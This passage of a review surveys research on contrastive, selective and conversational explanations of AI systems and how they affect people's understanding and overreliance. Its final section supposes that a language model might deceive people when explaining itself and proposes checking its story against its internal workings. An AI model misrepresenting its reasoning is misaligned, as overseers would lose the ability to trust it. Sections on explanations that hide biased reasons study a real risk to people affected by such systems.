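### Agents that learn from rewards

Both methods need a written description of the task, which an agent trained by reinforcement learning may not have. Such an agent learns by trial and error which actions tend to earn rewards. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) adds a structural causal model of the agent's surroundings. A person specifies which variables affect which, and a program learns the equations for those effects from the agent's experience. To explain why the agent did one thing rather than another, the program traces the effects of both actions through the model towards the agent's goals and cites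 the difference. For instance, in the strategy game StarCraft II, it can explain why the agent chose a particular building by citing what that building makes possible later.

The causal model describes how the game responds to actions, not how the trained network chooses them. An explanation can therefore be right about an action's effects but wrong about why the agent took it.

### Pruning reasons with the foil

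This gap is smaller when the reasons for acting are part of the program. In a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, designers write the agent's goals and the ways to achieve them as a tree. At some points in the tree the agent must do everything listed, and at others it chooses one option. Each option may have conditions, and the agent chooses according to its beliefs and preferences. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) describes a program that answers "Why did you do X instead of F?" by starting with the full list of reasons for X and removing those unrelated to F.

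In Winikoff's example, an agent wants coffee. It can get poor but free coffee from the kitchen, better coffee from Ann's office if she is in, or good but expensive coffee from a shop. The kitchen requires a staff card, either the agent's own or a colleague's. The agent fetches its own card and goes to the kitchen. There are six reasons for fetching the card, and the foil determines which of them the program keeps.

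| Reason for fetching its own card | Foil: borrow a colleague's card | Foil: go to the shop |
|---|---|---|
| It wanted kitchen coffee | drop | keep |
| A staff card was available | drop | keep |
| It had its own card | keep | keep |
| It preferred its own card to a colleague's | keep | keep |
| Ann was not in her office | drop | keep |
| It preferred the kitchen to the shop | drop | keep |

The program first finds the lowest point in the tree above both actions, which is where the agent chose between them. For the two cards, this is the goal of getting a staff card. The program drops the goals and conditions that both actions share, and the reasons for choices made higher up, such as kitchen over shop. It keeps the reasons for the choice itself and for anything further down the branch that led to X. It also drops the preconditions of earlier actions. Winikoff justifies this with Grice's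 maxims, arguing that someone who asks about this action presumably found the earlier ones unsurprising.

Winikoff gives the answer for the colleague's card. With the shop as the foil, the same rules remove none of the six reasons, because the two actions share only the general goal of getting coffee. The answer includes Ann's absence, which is irrelevant to the choice between kitchen and shop. The method therefore shortens an explanation most when the fact and the foil are close together in the tree. If the user names no foil, the program combines the answers for every action the agent could have taken at that point, which here also gives all six reasons.

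To measure how much shorter contrastive explanations are, Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees and compared full and contrastive explanations for each action and each possible foil. When the full explanation had more than ten reasons, the median length of the contrastive one stayed roughly constant, however long the full one was. This suggests that contrastive explanations could stay manageable for complicated agents, although people would not ask about every foil equally often.

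Winikoff then tested the explanations on people. After excluding those who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers, 104 participants remained. They read about a robot making pancakes and a drone helping in a search and rescue, with three situations for each. One group received full explanations, another contrastive ones and a third none. When the robot mixed the batter by hand, for example, the full explanation was that it wanted to make pancake mix, wanted to make pancakes and did not have a mixer. The contrastive explanation was only that it did not have a mixer.

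Participants who received contrastive explanations trusted both systems more than those who received full ones, by roughly half a point on a five-point scale. In two of the six situations, they were also more confident that the robot had done the right thing. They felt they understood the system better in only one situation, and this weak result could easily be due to chance, given that there were six comparisons. The two groups did not differ in their ratings of the explanations' quality or amount of detail.

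Neither kind of explanation produced more trust than no explanation. In two situations, participants who received full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than those who received none. Winikoff suggests that long or complicated explanations may reduce confidence. But the full explanations were single sentences with four reasons each, so length may not be the main problem. People may instead react badly to hearing what they already know, a possibility Winikoff cites from earlier work. The social cost in Chandra and colleagues' model of explanation would predict this.

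At the end, all participants compared the two kinds of explanation side by side. They preferred the contrastive one in two situations and the full one in two others, with no clear preference in the rest. The two where they preferred the full explanation were the same two where full explanations had been associated with lower confidence. People's preferences in a side-by-side comparison are therefore a poor guide to how an explanation will affect them.

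The contrastive explanations in those two situations had unhelpful foils. When the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, its explanation was "because I have a spatula". This explains why it didn't toss the pancake, but a participant wondering why it flipped the pancake at that moment would want to know that the first side was done. The drone explained that it was flying towards a charging station instead of charging because it wasn't at the station yet, and didn't mention its low battery. Winikoff recommends letting users state the foil themselves.

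The robot and the drone behaved sensibly throughout, so more trust was appropriate. The study therefore cannot show whether contrastive explanations would help people notice when an agent is making a mistake.

### Supervising a ship

A ship's officer who supervises an automatic collision-avoidance system mainly has to notice its mistakes. The system proposes a manoeuvre, and the officer approves it or takes control. In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026) built contrastive explanations for a system that scores each possible route and chooses the one with the lowest score. The score is the sum of seven terms, including collision risk, compliance with the international rules for preventing collisions, and changes of speed and course.

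The explanation cites the term on which the chosen route improves most over the foil. Suppose the system chooses a right turn, three of the terms have the values below, and the others are equal for both routes.

| Cost | Right turn (chosen) | Original route | Left turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | 2 | 20 | 4 |
| Breaking the rules | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Change of course | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 7 | 20 | 19 |

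The right turn's largest advantage over the original route is in collision risk, by 18, and its largest advantage over the left turn is in following the rules, by 10. The program converts that term into something an officer can use, such as how close the ships will come to each other or the number of the relevant rule. Since the system makes its choice by adding up these terms, the explanation is faithful but incomplete, because it omits terms that favour the foil. An officer would be told that the right turn is safer than the original route, but not that it takes the ship off course.

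Jose and colleagues showed four experienced officers videos of four encounters with other ships. Each video compared the proposed manoeuvre with the original route and with one alternative the researchers had picked. The officers generally found the explanations useful for understanding the system, but were less sure that they had enough information to accept or decline a manoeuvre. Their ratings of how the explanations affected their ability to react quickly suggested extra workload, which Jose and colleagues attribute to the additional reading. One officer largely ignored the explanations in a simple encounter because the route was clear from the map. Another thought the explanations could save time when several ships were involved. Jose and colleagues suggest providing explanations on request. Three of the four officers wanted to choose the alternative themselves.

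All four officers accepted the first two manoeuvres, but three declined the third, which involved two oncoming ships. They wanted to contact the other ships and choose a manoeuvre that would break one of the rules. The system's cost function has no term for talking to another ship, so its explanations could not address that option. The study had only four participants and no comparison group, and the officers could pause and rewind the videos, so it can suggest problems to look for but not measure how much the explanations help or how much work they add.

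### Agents without a written plan

An agent built on a large language model usually has no goal tree, list of preconditions or cost function. It chooses an action, such as editing a file or searching the web, by generating text.

Planning again is the easiest of these methods to transfer, because it only requires rerunning the agent. Suppose a coding agent rewrites a function, and the user wonders why it didn't change just one line. The user can restore the original files, tell the agent to change only that line, and compare the results. This shows what the foil would have led to, as it did for Tom and Jerry, but not why the agent chose otherwise. The agent may also behave differently from one run to the next, so a fair comparison needs several runs with and without the constraint. Some actions, such as sending an email, can only be repeated in a simulation.

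Model reconciliation is harder to transfer. If the user is puzzled because they don't know that another program relies on the old function, telling them this one fact would be a good explanation. But nobody has written down the agent's model of the task, so a program cannot search through the differences between that model and the user's, or check whether the agent's plan is optimal.

Winikoff suggests using policy graphs, which model an agent's observed behaviour, to explain agents that have no goal tree. Researchers have used such graphs to attribute beliefs and intentions to agents and to answer plain why-questions, and Winikoff's pruning could perhaps be added. But these beliefs and intentions would be an observer's interpretation, whereas the coffee agent's program contains the reasons it acts on. Some language-model agents write a plan before they act. One could prune that plan with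 a foil in the same way, but the answer would be faithful only if the plan determined what the agent did.

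## Do contrastive and selective explanations help the people who receive them?

People may like an AI system's explanations, understand the system, decide well with its help or learn to decide well without it, but one of these outcomes doesn't guarantee another. For example, a loan officer may like the explanations from the bank's AI system without understanding how it reaches its recommendations, or understand it and still approve the wrong loans. The officer may also decide well with its help but do no better than before when the system is down. Researchers measure the four outcomes differently. They measure liking with ratings. They can test understanding by asking people to predict what the system will do, but often they just ask people whether they understand it. They measure decisions by counting right answers given with the system's help, and learning by counting right answers after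 the help is removed.

### What people like

Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, surveyed 698 people. Each participant read about one AI decision, such as a refused loan, a warning of heart trouble, a driving app's prediction of a late arrival or a film recommendation, and then ranked six kinds of explanation for it. Three were contrastive. For a refused applicant, these would be comparisons with an imagined approval, with somebody who was approved, and with the applicant's own past. Two others described people who had received the same decision, one briefly and one in detail. The last listed every factor in the decision.

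On average, participants ranked the complete list highest for usefulness, trust and everything else they rated, although they found it harder to pick out what was important in it. Preferences varied widely between situations. For the refused loan, the most popular explanations were the imagined approval and the comparison with a successful applicant. For the late arrival, a comparison with the driver's usual trip did about as well as the complete list. In written comments, some participants disliked all comparisons, some objected only to comparisons with other people, and some liked reading about people similar to themselves.

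About a fifth of the participants justified their ranking by naming a factor that they thought did or did not matter. One wrote about unemployment, "There is no other reason that matters." These participants could not know what the imaginary bank's system had used, so they were judging how plausible the explanation was, not how faithful it was to the system. The survey also did not test whether anybody understood the systems. Winikoff's results suggest that rankings like these may not predict how an explanation will affect someone who receives only one.

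### Explanations and wrong advice

To decide well with an AI system, people have to notice when it is wrong. Accepting its wrong advice is called overreliance. Researchers hoped explanations would reduce overreliance by exposing the system's bad reasoning.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 33 experiments in which people classified things. Participants with AI advice and explanations did much better than those with no help, but most of the benefit came from the advice. Adding explanations to the advice improved accuracy by only 0.09 standard deviations, which would move an average participant from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. In the most rigorous experiments, the gain was 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. In experiments with a high risk of bias, it was 0.28.

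Counterfactual explanations had an estimated effect of −0.02, with a margin of error that included both a modest benefit and a modest harm. Haag found no significant difference between them and the other types of explanation, which listed influential features or showed similar examples. He did not separately examine explanations that predict the recipient's foil or select reasons for the recipient, so his results mainly apply to the standard methods.

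An average close to zero can result from two large effects that cancel out. In the experiment in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), people answered questions from a law school entrance exam with AI advice. According to *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), explanations improved their decisions when the AI was right and worsened them when it was wrong. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* suggests why earlier experiments had been more encouraging. Most used AI systems that were much more accurate than people, so anything that made participants agree with the AI more often would have raised their scores.

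Explanations written by language models can have the same effect. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), the explanations made participants follow the AI more often, largely on questions where it was wrong, and overall accuracy did not change. In *Unveiling the Hidden Layer*, Matschak, Ilja and colleagues (2026) found opposing effects in a price classification task with 200 participants. The explanations directly reduced overreliance on the AI, but they also made the AI seem more competent and more responsible for the result, which increased overreliance.

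Overreliance is avoidable, however. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking an explanation against what they stand to gain. In five experiments, 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with an AI's help. Their overreliance depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to use and how much money was at stake. This favours selective explanations, since a short explanation takes less effort to check, but it must still contain whatever would reveal the AI's mistake.

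### Selecting reasons with human input

Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Explanations*, proposed a general framework for using human input to select which of an AI system's reasons to show. People mark the reasons they consider worth showing for a few examples, and a small second model learns from their answers to make the selection in new cases. The selection can favour reasons that are relevant to the task, that would surprise the recipient, or that involve things the recipient could change. For example, a refused loan applicant who wants to reapply next year needs to know what they can change, while an engineer looking for faults needs to see the surprising reasons.

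Lai and colleagues tested selection for relevance. Participants judged whether film reviews were positive or negative with the help of a classifier, which highlighted the ten words that had influenced it most. The selective version of the explanation greyed out words that people would probably consider irrelevant, such as "this". The researchers chose the reviews so that the classifier misclassified half of them.

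The first experiment had 118 participants. One group wrote down the words they would use to judge ten sample reviews, and another criticised the words the classifier had highlighted. A control group gave no input and saw all the highlights. Both groups that gave input rated the system as more useful than the control group did and felt they understood it better, but they also found the task more demanding. Neither accuracy nor overreliance changed significantly. If anything, the people who wrote down their own words did slightly worse, perhaps because they supplied only 11 different words on average, nearly all of them positive, whereas the critics approved about 52.

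Everyone in that experiment had judged the same 20 reviews, and two of these caused a large share of the mistakes. So in the second experiment, with 161 new participants, some people received randomly chosen reviews. This time participants gave no input, and the second model learned from the majority opinion of the earlier critics. With random reviews, selective explanations reduced overreliance from 44.4% to 31.5% and raised accuracy from 74.6% to 81.8%. With the original 20 reviews, they again did not improve either measure, so the benefit may depend heavily on the cases people see.

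Some of the benefit in the first experiment seems to have come from giving input. Participants in both experiments felt that selective explanations helped them understand the classifier, but they rated it as more useful only if they had given input. Lai and colleagues therefore credit that gain, along with a slight gain in speed, to the input. They can't tell how much the input contributed, because no group gave input and then saw unselected explanations. The drop in overreliance occurred among people who had given no input, although Ahn and colleagues attribute it to letting users contribute.

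### Can selection hide the real reasons?

Selection probably reduced overreliance because the critics had knowledge of film reviews that the classifier lacked. When the classifier was wrong, the greyed-out words had often contributed to its error, and greying them out raised the share of the remaining highlights that supported the right answer from 35.9% to 43.5%.

But the classifier did use those words in its decision. Counting "this" as a sign of a bad film is a fault, and the selective display makes it less obvious. The explanation became more useful for judging the review but less informative about the classifier. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system, which highlights punctuation whenever its prediction is wrong, is an extreme case of the same problem.

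The stakes are higher with loans. Suppose a bank's system refuses people partly because of their postcode, but the people giving input consider only income and debts relevant. The selective explanation would play down the postcode and give the applicant reasons that sound fair. A bank that selected reasons by customer satisfaction would probably play down the postcode too, since many participants in the survey by Ahn and colleagues preferred reasons that matched their existing beliefs.

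Lai and colleagues acknowledge a "fundamental tension" between selecting reasons and being faithful. They reply that they select reasons to keep people from being overwhelmed, not to deceive them, and that people should control what they see. This is why they greyed out words instead of deleting them. Where faithfulness is critical, they suggest leaving the original explanation intact and marking the relevant parts. They also think the greyed-out words might help people notice errors by showing where the classifier's reasons differ from human ones, though they did not test this separately.

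This is a good reply when all the reasons fit on the screen. An explanation that consists of one spoken sentence has no room for the greyed-out reasons, so the recipient would have to know to ask for them. The reply also depends on the original list being faithful. Lai and colleagues produced theirs with LIME, a popular method that imitates the classifier near one input with a simpler model, so even the full list was an approximation. And selecting for relevance is the wrong goal for somebody checking a system for bias, who needs to see the postcode because it shouldn't be one of the reasons.

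### Learning to decide without the system

A loan officer who is always given the right answer may never learn to find it. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, blame this partly on "unilateral" explanations, which give reasons for the AI's recommendation without addressing what the user was thinking. They built a system that predicts the user's foil, the option the user would likely have chosen instead, and explains why the recommendation is better.

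The system has four modules. In one of the researchers' examples, it has to choose an exercise for Natalie, a retired 62-year-old who wants stronger muscles and more flexibility. The task model recommends pilates, which is the fact. The human model has learned from the choices of unaided people, and it predicts that most would pick resistance training, which becomes the foil. The contrast module then compares how well the two exercises suit Natalie's fitness, goals and preferences:

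difference on each feature = weight of the feature × (fit of the fact − fit of the foil)

The weights come from an expert's choices. A positive difference favours pilates and a negative one favours resistance training. Finally, the presentation module, a large language model, puts the differences into words and adds any common knowledge the reader may need. Natalie's explanation is that resistance training may be better for building muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility. The explanations for ships' officers, by contrast, left out whatever favoured the foil.

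In the experiment, 628 participants chose the best of seven exercises for a series of fictional people. They answered five questions alone, 14 with whatever help their group received, and five more alone. The AI was simulated and set to be right on ten of the 14 questions. Four groups received its recommendation with different explanations, and one group worked without AI. The table shows the average results, adjusted for how well people did on the first five questions.

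| Group | Right answers alone, afterwards | Right answers during the 14 questions | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | 31% | not applicable |
| Unilateral explanation | 39% | 58% | 58% |
| Contrast with predicted foil | 47% | 56% | 58% |
| Contrast with random foil | 41% | 54% | 54% |
| Contrast with participant's own first choice | 43% | 57% | 59% |

People who saw predicted foils learned 0.35 standard deviations more than those who saw unilateral explanations, or less than half a question out of five. They learned 0.65 standard deviations more than the group without AI, but this difference may be slightly inflated because the researchers excluded people who scored close to chance from the AI groups but not from the group without AI. When they had the AI's help, people were 0.15 standard deviations less accurate with predicted foils than with unilateral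 explanations. This difference was not significant, though the data are compatible with a small real loss.

It is less clear whether predicting the foil helped. Predicted foils beat random ones by 0.26 standard deviations, but the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.09). Buçinca and colleagues point out that even a random exercise was usually a sensible option, which would not be true of a random medical treatment. They also expect better results from a human model fitted to each user, since theirs made the same prediction for everyone.

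The results for people who chose first are harder to reconcile with this. Although the system had their actual foil, these people did not learn significantly more than those who received unilateral explanations. They also felt less competent and less free to choose, perhaps because the AI kept correcting them after they had committed to an answer. When they agreed with the AI, there was nothing to contrast, so they received a unilateral explanation. The design therefore can't separate the effect of the foil's quality from the effect of the explanation's timing.

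Participants' feelings of competence did not correlate with how much they learned. Those who scored high on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking gained more from predicted foils than those who scored low. The experiment tested participants immediately afterwards, so it can't show whether the learning lasted.

None of the contrastive designs significantly reduced overreliance. When the AI was wrong, participants with AI help answered only 14% of questions correctly, compared with 29% for people working alone. The design of the foils may be partly responsible. On these questions, the AI recommended the most popular wrong answer and the foil was the next most popular wrong answer, so the explanation never mentioned the correct one.

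### Evidence without a recommendation

Miller, whose survey did much to popularise contrastive explanation, now thinks such explanations can make this problem worse. He sees an explanation of why the system recommends A rather than B as a form of persuasion, because it gives only the case for A and against B. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) compares current systems to a friend called Bluster, who always tells you what to do and then justifies it. He would prefer systems to be like Prudence, a friend who asks what you are considering and offers evidence for and against it.

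He calls this approach evaluative AI. In his example, a doctor must choose among seven diagnoses for a skin lesion. The system highlights three likely ones without recommending any of them. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the system lists the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for it, and the asymmetric shape, itching and recent change of colour as evidence against it. The doctor can examine the other diagnoses in the same way, or ask for the evidence for one rather than another. The explanations can therefore still be contrastive, but they no longer justify a recommendation. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working tool of this kind for images of skin cancer.

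Miller recommends the approach for important decisions that people make rarely and have time to think about. He admits that it will probably take more effort, and that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too.

Tests have produced mixed results. In *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), participants classified house prices as low, medium or high. Those who received evidence made more accurate decisions and relied less on wrong advice than those who received recommendations, though they were slightly more likely to reject good advice. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no significant improvement when people estimated whether somebody earned more than the median income. His participants had to click to see the evidence, whereas some of it was visible from the start in the house price task, and they engaged with it only superficially.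 They also had 20 facts to consider about each person, compared with six in the house price task. Any of these differences could explain the conflicting results.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, looked at the kinds of mistakes people make as well as the number. Suppose two forensic analysts each examine 100 guilty and 100 innocent suspects. One correctly identifies 80 of the guilty and wrongly accuses 10 of the innocent. The other identifies 90 and wrongly accuses 20. Both are right 85% of the time, but the second analyst needs less evidence to accuse somebody. Signal detection theory measures this threshold with the formula

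c = −½ × [Z(hit rate) + Z(false alarm rate)]

Z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes about 1.28. The cautious analyst's c is 0.22 and the other's is −0.22.

In the experiment, 290 people looked at sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present. The AI was right 70% of the time. Accuracy did not differ significantly between groups, but people who received recommendations had lower thresholds than people who worked without AI. The difference was 0.19 for recommendations alone, 0.34 for recommendations with explanations, and 0.21 for recommendations with the option to explore alternatives, so adding evidence to a recommendation did not undo its effect. People who explored the evidence with no recommendation had about the same threshold as those without AI. They were also the slowest, taking 48.5 seconds per decision,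 compared with 28.9 for people who received only a recommendation.

Benk and Miller call the lower threshold a hidden bias. However, people were very cautious at baseline (c = 1.16), so the recommendations moved them closer to neutral. This shift would still mean more false accusations in a criminal investigation, but a doctor screening for cancer might welcome it because it would mean fewer missed tumours.

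## What does a conversation add to an explanation?

In most of the experiments described so far, participants received an explanation and could not reply to it. An explainer who sends a single message has to guess the recipient's foil and beliefs, and doesn't find out whether the message helped. Suppose a bank tells a rejected applicant that their debts are too high. If the applicant concludes that the bank approves everyone without debts, nobody at the bank will know about the misunderstanding.

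In a conversation, the explainer can ask what the recipient means, and the recipient can object to the explainer's answer. These exchanges could also help with model reconciliation, which corrects a person's mental model but assumes the machine already has a representation of that model.

### The moves in an explanatory dialogue

*A dialogue system specification for explanation* (Walton, 2011) describes explanation as a dialogue with an opening, an explanation stage and a closing. The dialogue succeeds if the explainer transfers understanding to the recipient. To check this, the two parties shift to a second kind of dialogue, called an examination.

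Somebody who asks "why" may want an explanation or an argument. Bex and Walton (2011), in *Combining Explanation and Argumentation in Dialogue*, distinguish the two by purpose. An argument tries to convince somebody of a claim they doubt, while an explanation helps them understand something they already accept. Under their dialogue rules, a person may request an explanation only of something both parties accept, and must say after each explanation whether they understood it. A loan applicant who asks "Why did you refuse me?" is requesting an explanation, because they accept that the bank refused them. But an applicant who asks "Why am I a bad risk?" may doubt that they are. If so, telling them how the program calculated their score would not answer their objection.

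Bex and Walton worked from theory and textbook examples. In *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) instead built a model by labelling the moves in 398 real explanation dialogues. These came from journalists' interviews, court transcripts, online question sessions and conversations with chatbots. In the model, somebody asks a question, and the explainer either answers it or asks for clarification. The recipient can then acknowledge the explanation, ask a follow-up question or challenge what the explainer said. A challenge starts an argument inside the explanation, and the explanation can resume afterwards.

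The bank in the earlier example approves a loan if income minus three times debts is at least £15,000. Nadia earns £30,000 and, according to the bank's records, owes £10,000. She opens by asking the bank's system why it refused her loan. The system asks for clarification about whether she is comparing this decision with last year's, when it approved her. She says yes, so it explains that she owed £4,000 then and owes £10,000 now. Nadia follows up by asking how far her debts would have to fall, and the system tells her £5,000. She then challenges its figures, because she repaid £6,000 last month. The system finds the missing payment and accepts her correction, and Nadia acknowledges that she now understands.

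The system's explanation was faithful, since the program did refuse Nadia because of the debt in its records. But the records were wrong, and the error was discovered only because she could object.

In Madumal and colleagues' model, the dialogue can end here, because the recipient's acknowledgement is the only check on understanding. Walton's system would also include an examination, in which the bank's system might ask Nadia whether it would approve her if she first borrowed another £2,000 elsewhere. If she says yes, she has not understood the rule, because £30,000 minus three times £6,000 is only £12,000.

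Madumal and colleagues tested their model on 14 people playing *Ticket to Ride*, a game about building railway routes. An assistant predicted the opponent's plans, partly from where the opponent was looking, and explained its predictions in a chat window. The players didn't know that a person was writing the assistant's messages. Of the 101 dialogues, 96 fitted the model. In the other five, moves overlapped, for example when a player started an argument without waiting for an answer to a question. However, the person writing the messages was following the model, so only the players' moves could test it. The study also did not measure whether the dialogues helped anyone understand the predictions.

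### Connecting questions to explanation tools

When someone types a question about a classifier, a dialogue system has to work out which calculation would answer it. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes an influential early system that did this with a language model. A user could ask how lowering glucose by ten would change the likelihood of diabetes in men over twenty. TalkToModel translated the question into commands that selected those men from the data, lowered their glucose values and ran the classifier again. It then put the results into a prewritten template. If the user then asked about raising glucose "for that group of men", another command retrieved the group from earlier in the conversation.

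The researchers trained the language model on automatically generated pairs of questions and commands, typically 20,000 to 40,000 per dataset, and prevented it from producing invalid commands. On three test datasets, the best version translated 64% to 77% of questions exactly. Accuracy fell to 24% to 51% on questions that needed a combination of commands missing from the training data.

TalkToModel also chose which explanation method to use. When a user asked which features mattered most, it ranked them with several methods and added random noise to the top features in each ranking. It then used the ranking for which this noise changed the prediction most, on the assumption that this ranking was the most faithful.

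Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel with a dashboard where users clicked through charts and menus. Forty-five healthcare workers and 13 machine-learning specialists each used both to answer questions about a diabetes classifier. The healthcare workers correctly answered 92% of the questions they attempted with TalkToModel and 66% with the dashboard. For the specialists, the figures were 100% and 63%. The median time per question was 76 seconds with TalkToModel and 159 seconds with the dashboard.

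People could answer most of these questions by looking something up, such as whether glucose mattered more than age for a particular patient. Almost half of the mistakes with the dashboard came from two questions that took several steps to answer. The study therefore shows that conversation can make explanations easier to find, but not that it helps people predict a classifier's behavior or notice its errors.

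Newer systems use general-purpose language models that can call tools, so developers no longer need to train a translator for each dataset. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, built one with GPT-5.1. The language model reads the question and selects a function from a list, ordinary code runs that function on the classifier, and the language model writes the reply. It selected an appropriate function for 83 of 100 sampled user questions. Unlike TalkToModel's templates, a language model that writes its own replies can add invented details to a result, so even a correct calculation may come with a misleading description.

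### Correcting a misreading

Xuan and colleagues first interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about a system that scored applications for a higher credit limit. The participants saw three explanations of one applicant's low score. A bar chart showed how much each feature had raised or lowered the score. A counterfactual gave the smallest changes that would have led to approval. A set of curves showed how the score would change if one feature varied and the others stayed the same.

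Participants usually understood what each explanation showed, but they drew conclusions that it did not support. For example, the bar chart can show that the applicant's number of loans lowered the score, but not whether more loans would raise it or lower it further. Four participants thought it also showed the effect of having more loans. Seven assumed that the features in the counterfactual had mattered most to the original score, although the choice of features can depend on how the program measures distance. All nine thought they could tell from the curves which features had mattered most.

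Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky". An explanation leaves out most of the details of how a program produced it, but people need some of those details to know what they can conclude from it. The participants lacked these details, so they made plausible assumptions about them.

More information did not reliably help participants. When they saw all three explanations on a dashboard, they tended to rely on a favourite and treat the others as confirmation. A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation did little better, because it never told them why the first explanation could not answer their question. One participant read about feature importance and still believed that the features in the counterfactual were the important ones.

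Explanation Navigator is a chatbot designed to correct these misreadings. It works out what the user wants to know and checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer it, using written notes on each explanation's purpose, how a program produces it and what it cannot show. If a user looking at the curves asks which feature mattered most, the system replies that the curves cannot rank the features because each curve shows the effect of changing only one. It then shows the bar chart, which does rank them. This design follows research on teaching, which has found that people are more likely to give up a misconception when they read both why it is wrong and what the right answer is.

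Xuan and colleagues tested the system with 316 people, who saw either the bar chart or the curves. One group had no chatbot, a second had a chatbot that explained what the chart or curves could not show but offered no alternative, and a third had the full system. Participants studied two applicants with this help, then answered ten questions about two new applicants without it. The right answer to six of the questions was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows how often participants recognised this.

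| Explanation | No chatbot | Limits explained | Limits explained and alternative shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar chart | 29% | 50% | 66% |
| Curves | 16% | 34% | 61% |

People with a chatbot did better on the four questions that the explanation could answer. For the bar chart, accuracy on those questions rose from 68% without a chatbot to 80% with the full system. The instructions had encouraged people with a chatbot to explore what the explanation could not show, which could have made them more likely to choose "cannot tell" in general, but that should have lowered their accuracy on these four questions.

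People with a chatbot took about 16 minutes to complete the study, compared with 10 for those without one, and some of the benefit may come from the extra time. Time cannot explain why the full system did better than the restricted version, since both took about equally long. The experiment did not include an ordinary chatbot, so the only evidence that one would not have been enough comes from the nine interviews. Even with the full system, participants missed more than a third of the questions that the explanation could not answer.

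### Does conversation increase overreliance?

A conversation that makes explanations easier to use may also make bad advice more persuasive. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), 306 people judged ten loan applications. They first decided alone, then saw the recommendation of an AI system with 70% accuracy, and could then change their decisions.

One group received only the recommendation, and another could also explore explanations on a dashboard. Two groups had chatbots that offered the same explanations through buttons and menus, and one of these chatbots also reminded participants of the features behind their own first decision. The last group could type questions to a chatbot that used GPT-4. The table shows the average results.

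| Group | Changed a wrong answer when the AI was right | Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 35% | 57% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 50% | 29% | 65% |
| Button chatbot | 60% | 23% | 67% |
| Button chatbot with reminders | 52% | 26% | 64% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 48% | 11% | 63% |

All four groups with explanations were significantly worse at resisting wrong advice than people who saw only the recommendation. The GPT-4 chatbot group was also significantly worse at this than the dashboard group, but the button chatbot groups did not differ significantly from the dashboard group. Since people with explanations accepted more good advice as well as more bad advice, their final accuracy changed little. The AI was wrong on only about three of the ten applications, so each participant had few chances to resist wrong advice. The researchers added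 the GPT-4 group as a follow-up to their original plan.

The chatbot with reminders drew on Miller's evaluative AI but still gave a recommendation, so its poor result is only weak evidence against his proposal.

The GPT-4 group spent an average of 62 minutes on the study, almost twice as long as the dashboard group. But there was less overlap between the features they said mattered most to their decisions and the features the AI relied on than in the other groups that received explanations. He and colleagues suspect an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people think they understand something in more detail than they do. They suggest that fluent answers strengthen this illusion by making explanations seem more plausible.

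Explanation Navigator might weaken this illusion by showing people the limits of an explanation. But Xuan and colleagues did not ask participants to accept or reject the AI's advice, so their experiment cannot show whether Explanation Navigator would reduce overreliance.

### Agentic interpretability

In all these systems, the user asks most of the questions, and the chatbot explains a separate program. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a language model should take the initiative in helping people understand it. Like a good teacher, it would offer clarifications the user hadn't asked for and suggest what to explore next. Over many turns, it would build a mental model of the user, including what they know and what confuses them, and use it to improve the user's mental model of the language model.

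Kim and colleagues argue that an explainer without a mental model of the user must rely on luck or very long answers. They also value the user's mental model of the system for its own sake, because they worry people will otherwise fall behind in understanding increasingly capable systems. They hope language models could even teach people concepts that humans do not yet have.

One imagined example is a model trained on the full history of an AI project, including its code changes, failed experiments and discussions. A developer who asked it about a bug might learn that a colleague had already tried the obvious fix. The model could then suggest a different hypothesis, based on what the developer seemed not to know.

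Kim and colleagues contrast their approach with "inspective" methods, which examine a model's internal components. For example, researchers might try to identify the group of components responsible for a behaviour, then switch them off to see whether the behaviour stops. This can be slow and hard for a layperson to follow, but it doesn't depend on the model's cooperation.

Kim and colleagues concede that agentic interpretability, which relies on conversation with the model, may miss important behaviours if the model is deceptive, and that inspective methods may be better for high-stakes safety work. In 2025 they thought most advanced models did not yet consistently show severe, overt deception, and they wanted people to use that period to catch up.

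They also suggest combining the two approaches in "open-model surgery". Researchers would change a model's internal workings while asking it to explain what was happening, much as surgeons talk to patients during some brain operations. A deceptive model would have to keep its story consistent with what the researchers could see. Inconsistencies might expose a lie, but only if the researchers understood the internal evidence well enough to notice them. An honest model could also contradict the evidence, because models often do not know why they behave as they do.

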